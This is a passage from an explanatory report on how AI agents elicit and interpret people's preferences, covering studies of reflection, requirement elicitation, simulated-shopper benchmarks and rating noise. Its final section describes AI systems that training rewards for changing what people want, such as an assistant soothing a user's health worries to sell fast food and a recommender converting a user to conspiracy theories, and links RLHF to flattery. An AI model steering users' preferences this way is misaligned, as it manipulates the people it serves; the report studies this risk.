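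The placebo shows that students didn't change their answers merely because somebody invited them to. It can't show whether they were using their judgement or trying to look consistent, because either motive would lead a student to leave consistent answers alone. A better control would use two questions that look alike but differ in a way that could justify different answers. Students using their judgement might keep their answers different, while those who just wanted to look consistent would make them match.

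One axiom that Benjamin and colleagues tested comes close to providing this control. Under this axiom, roughly, a choice should not depend on things that could have happened but didn't. The students had the same opportunities to revise their answers, yet violations of this axiom showed no sign of falling in either session. If the students had simply been making all their answers match, these violations should have fallen too. Still, this is only one axiom, and students may have found its violations harder to recognise as contradictions.

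The final figures also don't show whether the changes from the first session lasted, because the students had repeated the procedure by then. Finding out would require the answers they gave when they returned, before they saw another conflict.

Benjamin and colleagues estimated that the random error in students' answers fell by 70 per cent, with no systematic change in their average aversion to risk. We would expect this if reflection mainly removed noise from settled preferences. However, the estimate assumes that the students already had preferences of a standard form, so it can't be evidence that they did.

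The procedure is based on the idea that reconsidered choices are closer to what a person would prefer after full deliberation without errors of reasoning. Benjamin and colleagues acknowledge that this may not be true. Economists have found that removing one imperfection can make matters worse if others remain. For example, a student who understands the probabilities better but now feels judged may make choices that are further from what they would prefer after full deliberation.

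### A conversation that becomes a reward model

AI researchers have also built reflection into how they collect preferences. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) describes a system that discusses a value, such as respect, with one person and then judges an AI agent's behaviour by that person's standards.

The system first groups examples of the agent's behaviour and shows the person a typical one from each group. The person says whether the agent is being respectful, and why. A language model then guesses which features the person is relying on and suggests others to consider. The person explains whether these matter to them, and can revise their earlier judgements if the discussion has changed their mind.

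Once the person is satisfied, the system looks through a second set of examples for the one it is least sure about, using the formula

uncertainty = 1 − |P(respectful) − P(disrespectful)|

where the language model supplies both probabilities. If it gives 55 and 45 per cent for one example and 95 and 5 per cent for another, their uncertainties are 0.9 and 0.1, so it asks about the first. The reward model is just the language model with the whole conversation in front of it. When it sees new behaviour, it picks whichever label it considers more probable.

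Blair and colleagues first tested the system with 21 people, who judged how respectfully an agent behaved while picking apples among orchards that belonged to it and three others. After talking to the system for about 16 minutes, they labelled 50 scenes themselves. On scenes it had not learned from, the system scored 68 per cent for matching a person's labels, compared with 59 per cent for a version without the reflective discussion and 50 per cent for guessing. In a second test, nine people judged what a self-driving car should do when it could not avoid harming someone. The full system scored 65 per cent and the version without the discussion scored 53 per cent, but with so few people, the true gain could plausibly be anywhere between 4 and 27 percentage points.

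The system learned from only four examples per person in the first test and six in the second. A small neural network trained on 30 of a person's own labels scored 59 per cent on respect but 79 per cent on the car, so reflection did not always work better than collecting more labels. The system used GPT-3.5, an early language model, and a current model might predict people's labels better.

Reflection may have improved the scores by helping people explain views they already held, or by giving them new views that the language model could then read in the conversation. Interviews suggest that both happened. Some people kept their original definition of respect, while others revised theirs after seeing the system's suggestions.

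As in Li and colleagues' interviews, people gave their test judgements only after the conversation, so the scores don't distinguish preferences they already had from ones they formed during it. If the system suggests that a respectful agent clears up rubbish before it picks apples, and the person adopts that rule, the system will predict their labels well. Blair and colleagues could have measured how much the conversation changed people's judgements by having them label some scenes before it and again a week later.

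### Asking which value is wiser

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, set out to learn what people's values are and how they relate to each other. They had GPT-4 interview 500 Americans, representative of the country in age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant considered how a chatbot should answer one of three users: a Christian girl considering an abortion, a parent whose ten-year-old refused to do his homework, or a user asking what weapons the rioters had used at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021.

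The interviews were meant to get past slogans. If someone said that abortion is murder, GPT-4 might ask about a difficult choice they had made and what they had paid attention to. It recorded the answer on a *values card*, which lists what a person attends to because it matters in itself. Somebody choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend might look for one that is intimate and open at the right time. Only the intimacy would belong on the card, because the opening hours are a practical requirement. Of the participants, 97 per cent ended up with a card.

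To link the cards, GPT-4 wrote stories about people who moved from one value to another. Participants read three of these and said whether the person had become wiser. A value counts as wiser if it clarifies what was important about the old one or balances it with other concerns, so that the person no longer needs the old one. For example, participants thought it wiser for a chatbot to help users articulate their own understanding than to give them a list of viewpoints. If a majority agreed, the link became part of a *moral graph*, which had 85 values and 100 links in the end. Klingefjord and colleagues then used PageRank, an algorithm for ranking web pages, to find the winning values in each context.

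About 89 per cent of participants felt well represented, and about as many thought the graph was fair even if their own value had not won. Klingefjord and colleagues also point out that the graph had only one small cycle. This is weaker evidence of coherence than it sounds, because 84 links can connect 85 values without any cycles, so 100 links leave few chances for one.

A bigger problem is that participants judged stories that GPT-4 had written to make each change look like a gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the method susceptible to the model's biases. They could have tested for this by also showing people the reverse story. Suppose most readers think a parent becomes wiser by moving from firmness to patience, but most readers of an equally well-written story think the same of a parent who makes the opposite change. The link between the two values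 would then depend on which story GPT-4 happened to write.

More recent work has collected people's reasons without a guided interview. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel et al., 2026) used language models to turn annotators' written explanations and people's general statements about AI into a list of principles. In one example, a user writes nonsense and two chatbot replies ask for clarification. The annotator said they preferred the longer reply because the other one seemed dismissive. Without that explanation, their choice might have suggested a taste for detail.

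In a survey, people preferred these principles to ones inferred from choices alone. Models trained on the two lists performed about equally well on benchmarks, but the one trained on the new list emphasized ethics and safety more. Written reasons help when a choice could have several explanations. But annotators write them right after choosing, so if they constructed the preference on the spot, they may have constructed the reason too.

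### Judgements from questions nobody asks

A long conversation meant to reveal a person's preferences can change the person. Stuart Armstrong, who had shown with Mindermann that behaviour alone can't reveal a person's objective, tried to avoid this in *One-step hypothetical preferences*. He observes that people aren't thinking about most of their preferences at any given moment, but that a short question would bring them to mind. Each such question, called a *hypothetical*, leads the person to compare two sets of situations, S₁ and S₂, and make a judgement J(S₁, S₂). The sign of J shows which set they prefer, and its size shows how strongly.

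Armstrong requires each hypothetical to be the first a person is asked in some period, such as a week, so that earlier ones cannot influence the answer. Nobody could ask a person thousands of questions under this rule, so an AI system would have to estimate the person's answers. Some questions would be about familiar matters, while others, called *one-step hypotheticals*, would raise something new, such as whether a newly discovered tribe of Neanderthals should have human rights. These go one step beyond what the person has already considered, without a long process of reflection that could make them a very different person.

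The system then has to combine these judgements into a utility function. In his 2019 research agenda, Armstrong proposed doing this partly with *meta-preferences*, which are preferences about one's own preferences. For example, a smoker may want a cigarette but also want not to want it. The second preference is a reason to give the first less weight.

In a note added to his post, Armstrong predicts that answers to one-step hypotheticals will sometimes contradict each other depending on the phrasing and timing of the questions, and will do so more than answers to ordinary questions. He adds that the answers won't be completely random and that the pattern of contradictions is informative.

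A pattern of contradictions still doesn't determine a utility function. Suppose the tenant would value a minute at £13 if asked questions that begin with the journey, and at £7 if they begin with the rent. If the system considers equal numbers of each, the average is £10 and the near and far flats tie. With three journey questions for every rent question, the average is £11.50 and the system picks the near flat. With three rent questions for every journey question, the average is £8.50 and the system picks the far one. The tenant is the same in all three cases, and no mix of questions is obviously correct.

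Meta-preferences could settle the matter if they were more stable than the preferences they govern, but they may also depend on how the question is asked. The tenant might agree that a home should suit their daily life or that it should leave them money to save, depending on which they are asked about first. Asking which of these two meta-preferences they endorse raises the same problem. Eventually the designer has to decide which phrasings count, or keep the whole range from £7 to £13 and treat the preference as incomplete.

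A commenter asked Armstrong whether people might give a random answer and then stick to it to stay consistent. He replied that this wasn't really relevant because the system would not ask all the questions. Asking fewer questions is an advantage over a long interview, in which the first answer can influence the fiftieth, but it also makes the system's estimates hard to check. If the period is a week, the system can test only one estimate a week on the tenant, who may still remember the earlier questions.

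### When the order of reflection matters

People reflect in steps, and the order of those steps may affect which preferences they keep. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) distinguishes experiments that ask people to endorse an abstract axiom before they choose from those that confront them directly. Nielsen and Rehbeck asked for the endorsement first and found that people were more likely to change their choices than to drop the axiom. Slovic and Tversky had people choose before reading any arguments, and many continued to violate the principle afterward. The experiments differ in too many other ways to attribute the different results to order alone. Still, people may be more willing to treat a bet that violates a rule as a slip if they have just endorsed the rule than if they have just chosen the bet, when they may instead find the rule too strict.

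The agent could likewise ask the tenant to reconsider either of their conflicting answers first. If it starts with the matching rent, the tenant might picture a winter of 50-minute journeys and raise the figure from £1,450 to £1,530. A minute is then worth £11, which fits their choice of the near flat. If the agent starts with the choice between flats, the tenant might think about what else £300 a month could buy and switch to the far flat, which fits the original £8.30.

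In both cases, the tenant has seen the conflict, changed an answer for a good reason and arrived at a consistent view. They might still endorse either view a month later, so asking them again then would not tell the agent which one to use. Appealing to what the tenant would prefer after full deliberation and without errors may not help either. That identifies a single preference only if all careful reflection leads to the same view, and here it led to two different views with no obvious error in either case.

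A designer could choose an order in advance, such as having people settle general principles before particular cases. This would produce one answer, but the designer would need a reason for the order other than liking its results. The agent could instead act only on conclusions that people reach in both orders. It could then reserve the near flat if the rent fell to £1,400, because the tenant would prefer it whether a minute is worth £8.30 or £11. At £1,500 the tenant's preference would be incomplete, and the agent would need some other way to decide.

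The agent could also describe both lines of thought to the tenant, in random order, and ask which flat to reserve. The tenant would then at least know that starting from the other answer could have led them to the other flat.

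## Finding out what users require of an AI system

So far, the tenant's conflicting answers have only been about rent and travel time, which the tenant knew about before speaking to the agent. Flats differ in many other ways. Suppose the agent arranges a viewing of the near flat, and the tenant finds that the bedroom overlooks a bus depot. The tenant now wants somewhere quiet, but hadn't thought to ask for this on the first day, so a list of requirements made then would have left it out.

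*Requirement elicitation* means working out with users what a system or its results must do, before or while the system produces those results. People often can't say what they need until they have seen some results, which makes it hard to collect all the requirements before starting work, even though that would be simplest.

### Criteria that change during grading

Developers testing a language model often discover, while grading a batch of outputs, that the criteria they wrote down were wrong or incomplete. Shankar and colleagues named this *criteria drift* in 2024, as *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) recounts.

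A developer grading summaries of customer complaints might start with one criterion, that a summary should have no more than three sentences. If the tenth summary is short enough but leaves out the refund the customer asked for, she adds a criterion about refunds. Her first nine grades are then out of date, and when she regrades those summaries she may find another criterion to add.

A developer who revises her criteria to require that summaries mention refunds probably wanted this all along, and would have said so if someone had asked. Another developer might start marking down cheerful replies after reading fifty of them, although the first few hadn't bothered him. He has also revised his criteria, but it is much less clear that he has discovered something he always wanted.

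Tools can allow for drift by starting from outputs instead of a list of criteria. Shankar and colleagues' system, EvalGen, suggests criteria based on the user's analysis of outputs. *Who's Keeping Score?* presents Attune, which applies a similar idea to numerical scores. Scoring is harder because the user needs criteria that describe what outputs with the same score share and how they differ from outputs with other scores. The resulting rules must also cover every output, including unusual ones.

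Drift also makes it hard to tell whether a system has improved. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) describes a way to correct for this. The researchers tuned a system that generates research ideas to match people's ratings, then collected a second wave of ratings from the same people. Both waves included a set of control ideas. If someone's average rating of the control ideas rises from 5 to 6 while their average rating of the system's ideas rises from 5 to 6.5, the researchers subtract the one-point rise, since the control ideas haven't improved, and credit the system with half a point. The correction assumes that the person's standards changed equally for both sets of ideas, so it would miss a growing dislike of a feature found only in the system's ideas.

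Many developers now use a language model as the grader, and revising a criterion achieves nothing if the model's verdicts don't change with it. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested this on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a benchmark of health questions. The researchers kept each conversation and reply the same but reversed the criterion, so the verdict should have reversed too. It reversed in only 16.8 per cent of cases with the model Gemma and 32.2 per cent with LLaMA. Some of the reversed criteria may not have been exact opposites, since a reply can fail both "recommends rest" and "recommends exercise". But the researchers checked the pairs by hand, so this probably doesn't explain most of the failures. A developer whose criteria have changed should therefore check that the automated grades have changed accordingly.

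### Features that users have to learn about

In *Beyond expert users*, Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) argue that AI agents wrongly treat everyone as an expert who could state all their preferences if asked. Their example is a beginner buying hiking boots, who can name a size and a budget but may not know that boots come in different widths, or that the depth of the lugs on the sole affects which terrain is safe. Asking this person about lug depth would be useless until somebody explained what it was.

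CoPref, a proposed model of such users, borrows three types of product feature from information economics. The types differ in what a person needs before they can form a preference.

| Type of feature | What the person needs | Example for the tenant |
|---|---|---|
| Search | A question | The rent |
| Experience | An example to react to | How noisy the street is |
| Credence | An explanation | Whether the lease has a break clause |

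In CoPref, a user has a target item, *x*\*, and for each feature prefers whatever value *x*\* has. But at any point in the conversation, the user is aware of only some features, which form the *preference state*. A feature joins the preference state when the agent mentions it in a way that suits its type. A question, an example or an explanation is enough for a search feature. When the agent makes its recommendations, the user judges them only on the features in the preference state.

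Saracay and colleagues tested whether people need all three kinds of help by asking 25 people to imagine shopping for a sweater with an AI agent. Each person saw questions about ten features, such as price, neckline and material. They could answer a question straight away, ask to see examples, or ask for an explanation. Everybody asked for help with at least one feature, and 44 per cent asked for examples on some features and explanations on others. People stated a preference 85 per cent of the time after seeing examples and 75 per cent of the time after an explanation. They needed help with different features, so an agent can't rely on a fixed list of difficult ones.

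The 85 and 75 per cent figures are weaker evidence than they look, because Saracay and colleagues counted a preference as "unlocked" if the person wrote anything. Somebody who looked at three necklines and typed "V-neck, I suppose" would count. The study had no comparison group that saw the question again without examples or explanations, and it didn't repeat the questions on another day. It shows that examples and explanations get people to answer, but some of the answers could be non-attitudes, given by people with no real preference.

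Saracay and colleagues then built CoShop, a benchmark in which agents help simulated shoppers find clothes, films or books. Each type of product has 100 shoppers, each based on a real person's records. The target is the last item that person bought or rated at least four stars out of five. A language model plays the shopper, using only the information in the shopper's preference state. The agent has up to five turns of conversation, in which it can ask up to 20 questions and show up to 10 items. It then searches the catalogue and recommends five items. The shopper picks one, and the pair succeed if it is the target.

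When Claude Sonnet 4.6 had all the shopper's preferences from the start, it scored 94.3 per cent on average across the three types of product. When it had to learn them through conversation, the pair scored 27.6 per cent. The best scores through conversation among the five models were 56 per cent for clothes, by GPT-5.2, 46 per cent for films and 20 per cent for books. Newer models may do better.

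The models lost accuracy partly because they could ask only 20 questions. A typical film had about 88 relevant features, so the models could cover only a fraction of them unless each question covered several. Even with shoppers who could answer any question, GPT-5.2 scored only 57.0 per cent. Its score fell to 27.7 per cent when some features needed an example or an explanation.

None of the models explained technical features without being asked, although their instructions summarised the theory of search, experience and credence features. They mostly asked questions and showed items. A fifth of GPT-5.2's questions asked shoppers to confirm what they had already said, and 37 per cent of its conversations stopped after two turns. When models showed items, they tended to describe features the shopper already knew about. By the end of the conversation, shoppers were aware of at most 54 per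 cent of the relevant features on average, whichever model they used. This may be a slight underestimate, because another language model identified which features each question referred to, and it was right only 74 per cent of the time.

Saracay and colleagues replaced the models' descriptions of items with complete descriptions from the catalogue. With GPT-4.1 mini, the share of features that shoppers knew about rose from 44 to 61 per cent, and the pair's success rate rose from 36 to 46 per cent. But these shoppers were simulated, and they formed a preference about every feature as soon as the agent mentioned it. A human shopper given descriptions of all the features, of which each catalogue had between 77 and 102, would probably skip most of them.

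Another result is more encouraging for human oversight. For every model, shoppers who were aware of all their preferences and had complete descriptions of the five recommendations picked the target more often than the agent had ranked it first. Similarly, the agent could tell the tenant what a break clause is before asking which flat to reserve, instead of using that information only to choose a flat itself.

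Saracay and colleagues present CoPref as a model of how people construct preferences, but in this report's terms, its simulated shopper starts with a complete latent preference and gradually becomes aware of it. The target is fixed before the conversation begins, so a shopper who learns what lug depth means always wants the lug depth of the target boots, and no example or explanation can change that. A feature that enters the preference state also never leaves it.

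The CoShop paper acknowledges that real users may forget or revise their preferences, and says that leaving this out makes the simulated shoppers easier to work with. The omission also changes which agents do well. Two agents might lead a real beginner to different pairs of boots, one by emphasising grip and the other comfort, and the beginner might be equally happy with either pair. CoShop would count at least one of these outcomes as a failure. It also couldn't detect an agent that used slanted explanations to talk people into a value, because its shoppers' preferences are fixed.

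A benchmark fixes the answer in advance so that there is something to score against. *PrefIx* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this for preferences about how an agent behaves, such as how often it should ask for confirmation. It gives each simulated user one of 31 settings, which the user hints at but never states. To study how people construct their preferences, researchers would need real people and a different measure of success, such as whether someone who chose a pair of boots still wears them a year later.

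### Preferences that arise on seeing an alternative

Some evidence from real users comes from research on generative interfaces, in which an AI system builds a working tool on request, such as a page for planning a trip. In *Elicitive User Interfaces*, Kim, Xia and colleagues (2026) began by showing ten people ready-made interfaces and asking what they would change. The participants suggested 332 changes, but some said that a polished interface discouraged them from thinking about changes. One said that shadows and rounded edges made a page look like a finished product, whereas with plain boxes he would have known he could still alter it. Seeing a result can therefore help people discover what they want, but one that looks finished can keep them from noticing other options.

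Kim and colleagues built a system called Ditto that marks some of the decisions it makes for the user. It might offer a calendar in place of a list, tag a weekly budget it assumed, or show a rough sketch before building the page. Twelve people used it for three tasks each. They saw 330 marks and acted on 139 of them. They rated 169 preferences and said that 63 per cent had occurred to them only when they saw the mark.

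The 63 per cent figure relies on people's memory of what they had been thinking. The study also had no version of Ditto without marks, so we don't know how many of these preferences people would have formed anyway. When people expressed a preference through a mark, they picked one of the alternatives on offer 79 per cent of the time. They may have wanted that alternative, or just found it the easiest way to answer.

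Kim and colleagues also looked for preferences that carried over between sessions. They found little sign that people chose the same kinds of interface again, but every session involved a different task, and only six pairs of choices were similar enough to compare. Preferences about being asked were steadier. People who welcomed the marks in their first two sessions also tended to welcome them in the third, with a correlation of 0.69. Three of the twelve participants then used Ditto for their own projects over several days, and all three wanted it to keep a single profile of how they liked to be asked, which they could adjust for particular tasks.

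These samples are very small, but it seems plausible that an agent could learn how to question someone before it learned what they wanted. A tenant who dislikes confirming every detail will probably still dislike it next month, even if a few viewings change their mind about balconies.

### Stating a preference or showing it

An agent could also learn from a person's choices instead of a list of requirements. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compared this approach with written instructions. In the study, 267 Americans chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, then wrote a prompt telling an AI agent how to choose for them. They had a reason to write a good prompt, because an AI agent's choices could determine their bonus. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 received a person's 13 choices, and another received only their prompt. Each copy then had to predict which lotteries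 the person would choose from 13 new pairs.

The copy given the choices predicted 74 per cent of the new choices correctly, and the copy given the prompt predicted 71 per cent. The difference is small but statistically reliable. Claude predicted 65 per cent correctly without any information about the person, presumably because many people choose alike. Thirteen choices therefore improved accuracy by nine percentage points, and a prompt improved it by six.

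Two choices were enough to match a prompt when they were answers to the harder questions. Two easy questions, such as a choice between a lottery and a plainly better one, brought Claude to only 68 per cent. Nearly everyone answers an easy question the same way, so it has little expected information gain.

Part of the problem was how people wrote their prompts. Ellis and Huang had Claude write a prompt for each person based on the person's 13 choices, and a copy of Claude that saw only this prompt predicted 73 per cent of choices correctly. A prompt can evidently convey most of the information in the choices, but many people didn't write one that did. Claude's prompts averaged 1,546 characters and people's averaged 239. People often wrote about the "highest" prize or the "chance" of winning, while Claude more often mentioned "expected value".

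People whose choices violated expected utility theory more often, as in Allais's problem, were harder to predict from either their prompts or their choices. Each additional violation lowered the accuracy of predictions from prompts by 4.1 points and from choices by 2.6. Ellis and Huang suggest that these people have more complicated preferences, which are harder to describe but still affect their choices. They may instead describe a rule they would like to follow and then not follow it. In that case, their choices are a better guide to what they will do, but may not be a better guide to what an agent should do for them.

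The comparison also favours choices because Ellis and Huang judged both methods by how well they predicted further choices. If people weigh prizes and probabilities differently when choosing than when pricing, as the experiments on preference reversal found, past choices should predict future choices particularly well. A test that asked people to price the new lotteries might have had a different winner. But people could look back at their 13 choices while writing their prompts, which should have improved the prompts.

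Ellis and Huang also asked people which of the two sources they wanted an agent to use. Excluding ties, 56 per cent picked the one that predicted their choices better, which is not reliably different from the 50 per cent expected by chance. Most people picked the source they believed was better, so the wrong picks came mostly from wrong beliefs about which source that was. However, each source made only 13 predictions for each person, so one lucky guess could change a score by nearly eight percentage points. For some people, one source may have scored higher only by chance, which they could not have been expected to predict.

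An agent that has both a user's choices and a prompt must decide which to follow when they disagree. Predictions from the two conflicted about a quarter of the time. When given both, Claude followed the prompt in 67 per cent of these conflicts and GPT-5.4 in 49 per cent. Two tenants with the same history and instructions could therefore end up in different flats because they used different models.

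### What the missing 26 per cent could be

Given 13 of a person's choices, a capable model predicted only 74 per cent of their later ones. The other 26 per cent might be noise, and several results seem to support this. A standard economic model that estimates each person's attitude to risk did about equally well, at 75 per cent. So did a model based on prospect theory, which allows for Allais's pattern. Claude also predicted 99 per cent of choices correctly on easy questions but only 69 per cent on hard ones, where we would expect people to waver.

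But all these methods used the same 13 choices, so their similar scores suggest that Claude made good use of the information it had, not that there was nothing more to learn about the person. Someone might have a stable preference that depends on a feature of the lotteries that the first 13 pairs didn't reveal.

To measure noise in people's answers, a researcher has to ask them the same question twice. Suppose that each time a person sees a hard question, they pick their usual option with probability *q*. Then no method can predict more than a share *q* of their answers, and two answers to the same question agree with probability *q*² + (1 − *q*)², as in the retest of chatbot replies.

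If noise explains every wrong prediction on the hard questions, *q* is 0.69, and people who saw the same question twice would give the same answer 57 per cent of the time, which is little better than chance. If they instead gave the same answer 82 per cent of the time, *q* would be 0.9, and better information or a better method could raise the accuracy from 69 to as much as 90 per cent.

That retest also showed that people can produce the same agreement rate by making occasional errors on every question or by answering some questions consistently and the rest at random. If answers agree 75 per cent of the time, the limit on accuracy is 85 per cent in the first case but only 75 per cent in the second, so a researcher needs the agreement rate for each question.

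Ellis and Huang's second set of lotteries was new, so their 74 per cent doesn't measure these rates. Some noise is likely, because they took four of their hard questions from Agranov and Ortoleva, whose students often answered such questions differently on different occasions, though those were other people in another setting. Most of Ellis and Huang's later easy and hard questions were slight variations on earlier ones, which is the closest their design comes to a retest. Comparing people's answers to the earlier and later versions would give a rough idea of how consistent they were.

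Even with a good estimate of the noise, we would not know how well the agent had served people. Agranov and Ortoleva concluded that most students who gave inconsistent answers were varying them on purpose. If someone would be content with either lottery, an agent that picks the "wrong" one does them no harm, yet the match rate penalizes that choice as much as choosing $98 over $103. It would be more useful to know how often an agent reserving a flat makes choices that people would pay to undo.

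### Turning vague words into tests

Suppose a tenant asks an AI agent to find a quiet flat. The agent must decide what counts as quiet before it can search. It could look up traffic noise at night, rule out flats whose bedrooms face a main road, or ask about the neighbours, and each test would produce a different list of flats. *Let Me Clarify* (Holter, Sevastjanova and colleagues, 2026) calls such a description a *soft attribute* and defines its softness as the range of valid interpretations it allows.

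To see whether people share this notion, the researchers asked 62 people about descriptions of school essays, which ranged from fairly definite (having an introduction, body and conclusion) to vaguer (being well argued). People first wrote down how they would interpret or measure some of the descriptions, and later rated the softness of others. Descriptions that produced more distinct interpretations tended to be rated softer, with a correlation of 0.73. The two researchers who counted the interpretations produced similar totals but often disagreed about which answers meant the same thing.

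The AttriFy system estimates softness automatically. A language model writes ten ways of judging an essay by the description. AttriFy then uses their similarity in meaning to calculate an effective number of different interpretations, which is one if all ten mean the same thing and ten if they are unrelated. It converts this number to a softness score from 0 to 100. If the score is 65 or above, it asks the user a clarifying question. Otherwise, it writes a short program to measure the attribute and asks the user to accept, reject or refine it. For "take a clear stance", the program might look for a sentence in the first paragraph that states a position.

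Holter and colleagues compared AttriFy with an ordinary chat that wrote the same kind of program but did so at every step. Thirty-two people used both tools, spending 15 minutes on each. The researchers found no significant differences in how well people felt they could express what they meant, how much control they felt they had, or how much effort it took. Asked which they would use again, 12 people chose AttriFy, 16 chose the ordinary chat and four had no preference. Most of those with a preference chose the tool they had used second.

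Clarifying questions also didn't reliably make descriptions more definite. From one answer to the next, the softness score rose 85 times, fell 89 times and stayed the same 10 times. One person started with "strong reasoning" and went on to ask for empirical evidence, peer-reviewed sources and integration of the findings, and the score rose from 39 to 62. Holter and colleagues suggest that a more detailed description can be harder to turn into a program because the program has to combine all the details.

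People accepted about nine in ten of the measures that either tool proposed. But when the researchers ran the programs on 200 essays, 38 per cent of the programs gave more than half the essays a score of zero. Nearly two thirds relied on fixed lists of words. A zero can be correct, since most essays may lack the quality being measured, but a measure of creativity that counts words from a list is unlikely to be what a teacher had in mind. Users saw a description of each program and could look at its scores, but they may have approved the idea of measuring creativity without checking whether the program did so. An agent shouldn't treat a user's approval as proof that it has found a requirement. It could instead show the user the essays that the program ranks highest and lowest and ask whether the order looks right.

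A requirement can be vague even if it contains a number. Wang and Chen (2026), in *Conjecture and Inquiry*, give the example of medical software that must process heart signals at no less than 1,000 Hz. An engineer still needs to know whether 990 Hz would be a complete failure or nearly as good. Their system, IRAP, represents the answer as a function that gives each frequency *x* a satisfaction score from 0 to 1. One possibility is

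satisfaction = 0 if *x* is 900 or less

satisfaction = (*x* − 900) / 100 if *x* is between 900 and 1,000

satisfaction = 1 if *x* is 1,000 or more

With this function, 990 Hz scores 0.9 and 950 Hz scores 0.5. A stricter client might want the score to reach zero at 980 Hz, and a more ambitious one might reserve some of the score for frequencies up to 1,500 Hz.

IRAP first works out whether the requirement sets a minimum, a maximum or an exact value, and extracts the number. It drafts a function with a tolerance of 10 per cent, which here puts the lower limit at 900 Hz. It then finds the most similar requirement it has dealt with before and makes the same changes to the new draft that turned the earlier draft into its final version. Finally, the client answers up to five rounds of multiple-choice questions, each of which adds, removes or moves a point on the graph.

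Wang and Chen tested IRAP on 93 requirements from real software projects, and it generally came closer to the correct functions than ten other methods. On the largest set, its average error was 0.014 on the satisfaction scale, compared with 0.178 for the best alternatives. But Wang, Chen and their collaborators chose the correct functions by discussing how many points each should have until they largely agreed, then voting on the values. The software engineers answered IRAP's questions with these functions in mind.

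The test therefore shows that someone who already knows which function they want can reach it in a few rounds. Wang and Chen write that clients often don't know this until they see a function drawn. Such a client might accept a 10 per cent tolerance mainly because the draft contained it. Researchers could check this by giving engineers a requirement with no agreed answer, starting half of them from a tolerance of 10 per cent and half from 30, and seeing whether the two groups end up with the same function.

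## When the questioning changes what people want

If an engineer accepts a 10 per cent tolerance because the draft contained it, IRAP has influenced the engineer by accident, since nobody trained it to produce requirements that are easy to meet. But developers train many AI systems to leave people satisfied, which can reward a system for changing what people want, even if nobody intended it.

### How training can reward steering

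Suppose a developer trains an AI letting agent on the ratings, from 0 to 10, that tenants give it after moving in. The agent happens to ask about the commute first in half of its conversations and about the rent first in the other half. As query theory predicts, tenants asked about the commute first tend to want a flat near the office, and the others tend to want a cheap one farther out. Flats near the office are scarce, so the agent often disappoints the first group, whose ratings average 6. It can nearly always satisfy the second group, whose ratings average 8.

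Reinforcement learning makes whatever led to higher ratings more common, so the agent asks about rent first more often, and its average rating climbs from 7 towards 8. The rating rises because more tenants come to want what the agent has to offer. The agent hasn't found any better flats or said anything false, and the tenants are sincerely satisfied.

When a system's score depends on what people want at the time of scoring, and the system's actions affect what they want, training can raise the score either by meeting people's preferences or by changing them. It will tend to produce whichever is easier, even if the system has no intention of manipulating anyone.

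*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) gives a more troubling example. Alice asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. But the assistant's training rewards it for her future satisfaction, which it can increase more by soothing her worries about her health than by encouraging good habits. So it soothes her worries and helps her order fast food. Alice ends up truly satisfied with an outcome that would have horrified her at the start.

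It is unclear how often this happens in practice. Kanwal and Tran cite a Facebook experiment on 689,003 people in which changes to their feeds shifted the emotions they expressed. They also cite a study in which people who gave up Facebook before the 2018 US election became less polarised. These results show that a system can affect people on a large scale, but not that any system has learned through training to exploit that ability.

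### Making preferences part of the state

Developers usually describe a reinforcement learning task as a *Markov decision process*. This specifies the possible states of the world, the actions available to the system, the chance that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each step. The reward function stays the same throughout. Carroll and colleagues propose a *dynamic reward* version, in which the reward function depends on a variable θ that can change:

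reward = R_θ(state, action, next state)

P(next state, next θ | state, θ, action)

Here θ stands for anything that affects how a person evaluates what happens, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. In the second line, the system's action helps determine the next θ, so the system can influence the person.

Suppose the tenant rents for a year and the agent can follow one of three plans. It can reserve the near flat and say no more, or it can reserve either the middle flat or the far one and send the tenant a message every morning about the pleasures of train travel. After six months, the messages have made the tenant enjoy long journeys and think central flats are a waste of money. The second column shows how the tenant would rate six months of each plan by their original preferences, and the third shows how they would rate it by their changed ones.

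| Plan | Original rating | Changed rating | Year by initial preferences | Year by preferences at the time | Year by final preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near flat, no messages | 7 | 3 | **14** | 14 | 14 |
| Middle flat, messages | 6 | 9 | 12 | **15** | 18 |
| Far flat, messages | 2 | 10 | 4 | 12 | **20** |

The near flat scores 14 in every column because that plan never changes the tenant's preferences. If the agent goes by the tenant's initial preferences, it should choose the near flat. If it judges each half of the year by the preferences the tenant has at the time, it should choose the middle flat, which scores 6 + 9 = 15. If it judges the whole year by the tenant's final preferences, it should choose the far flat.

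Carroll and colleagues call a case *normatively ambiguous* when no plan is best according to every reward function the person could come to have. They assume that the system knows all these reward functions and how its actions affect them, so more accurate elicitation would not remove the ambiguity. In the example, the agent still has three answers even though it knows every rating in the table.

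### What each way of judging rewards

Anyone who uses an existing method has in effect already chosen one of these columns. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning evaluate each moment by the person's preferences at the time, because they count clicks as they happen. They compare standard RLHF to judging by final preferences, since annotators rate a response after it has affected them. This would help explain why language models learn to flatter people. The comparison is loose, because a model has much less opportunity to change someone with a single reply than with a year of messages.

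In another of their examples, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which he doesn't want to see. Bob gives the first showing a reward of −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then gives each later showing +100. After three showings the total is +100, so a system that judges by preferences at the time will convert Bob if it plans at least three steps ahead. A system that judges by final preferences will convert him even if it plans only one step ahead, because his original objection never counts.

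Judging a system by people's initial preferences seems safer because the system gains nothing by changing the standard it has to meet, but it can still serve people badly. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, the system will keep him one, and will even convert him back if he changes his mind. It can also change people for the worse to give them what they first wanted. In a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he will dislike the life once he has it. A system that serves his initial preferences will make him a poet and keep him one even though he is miserable.

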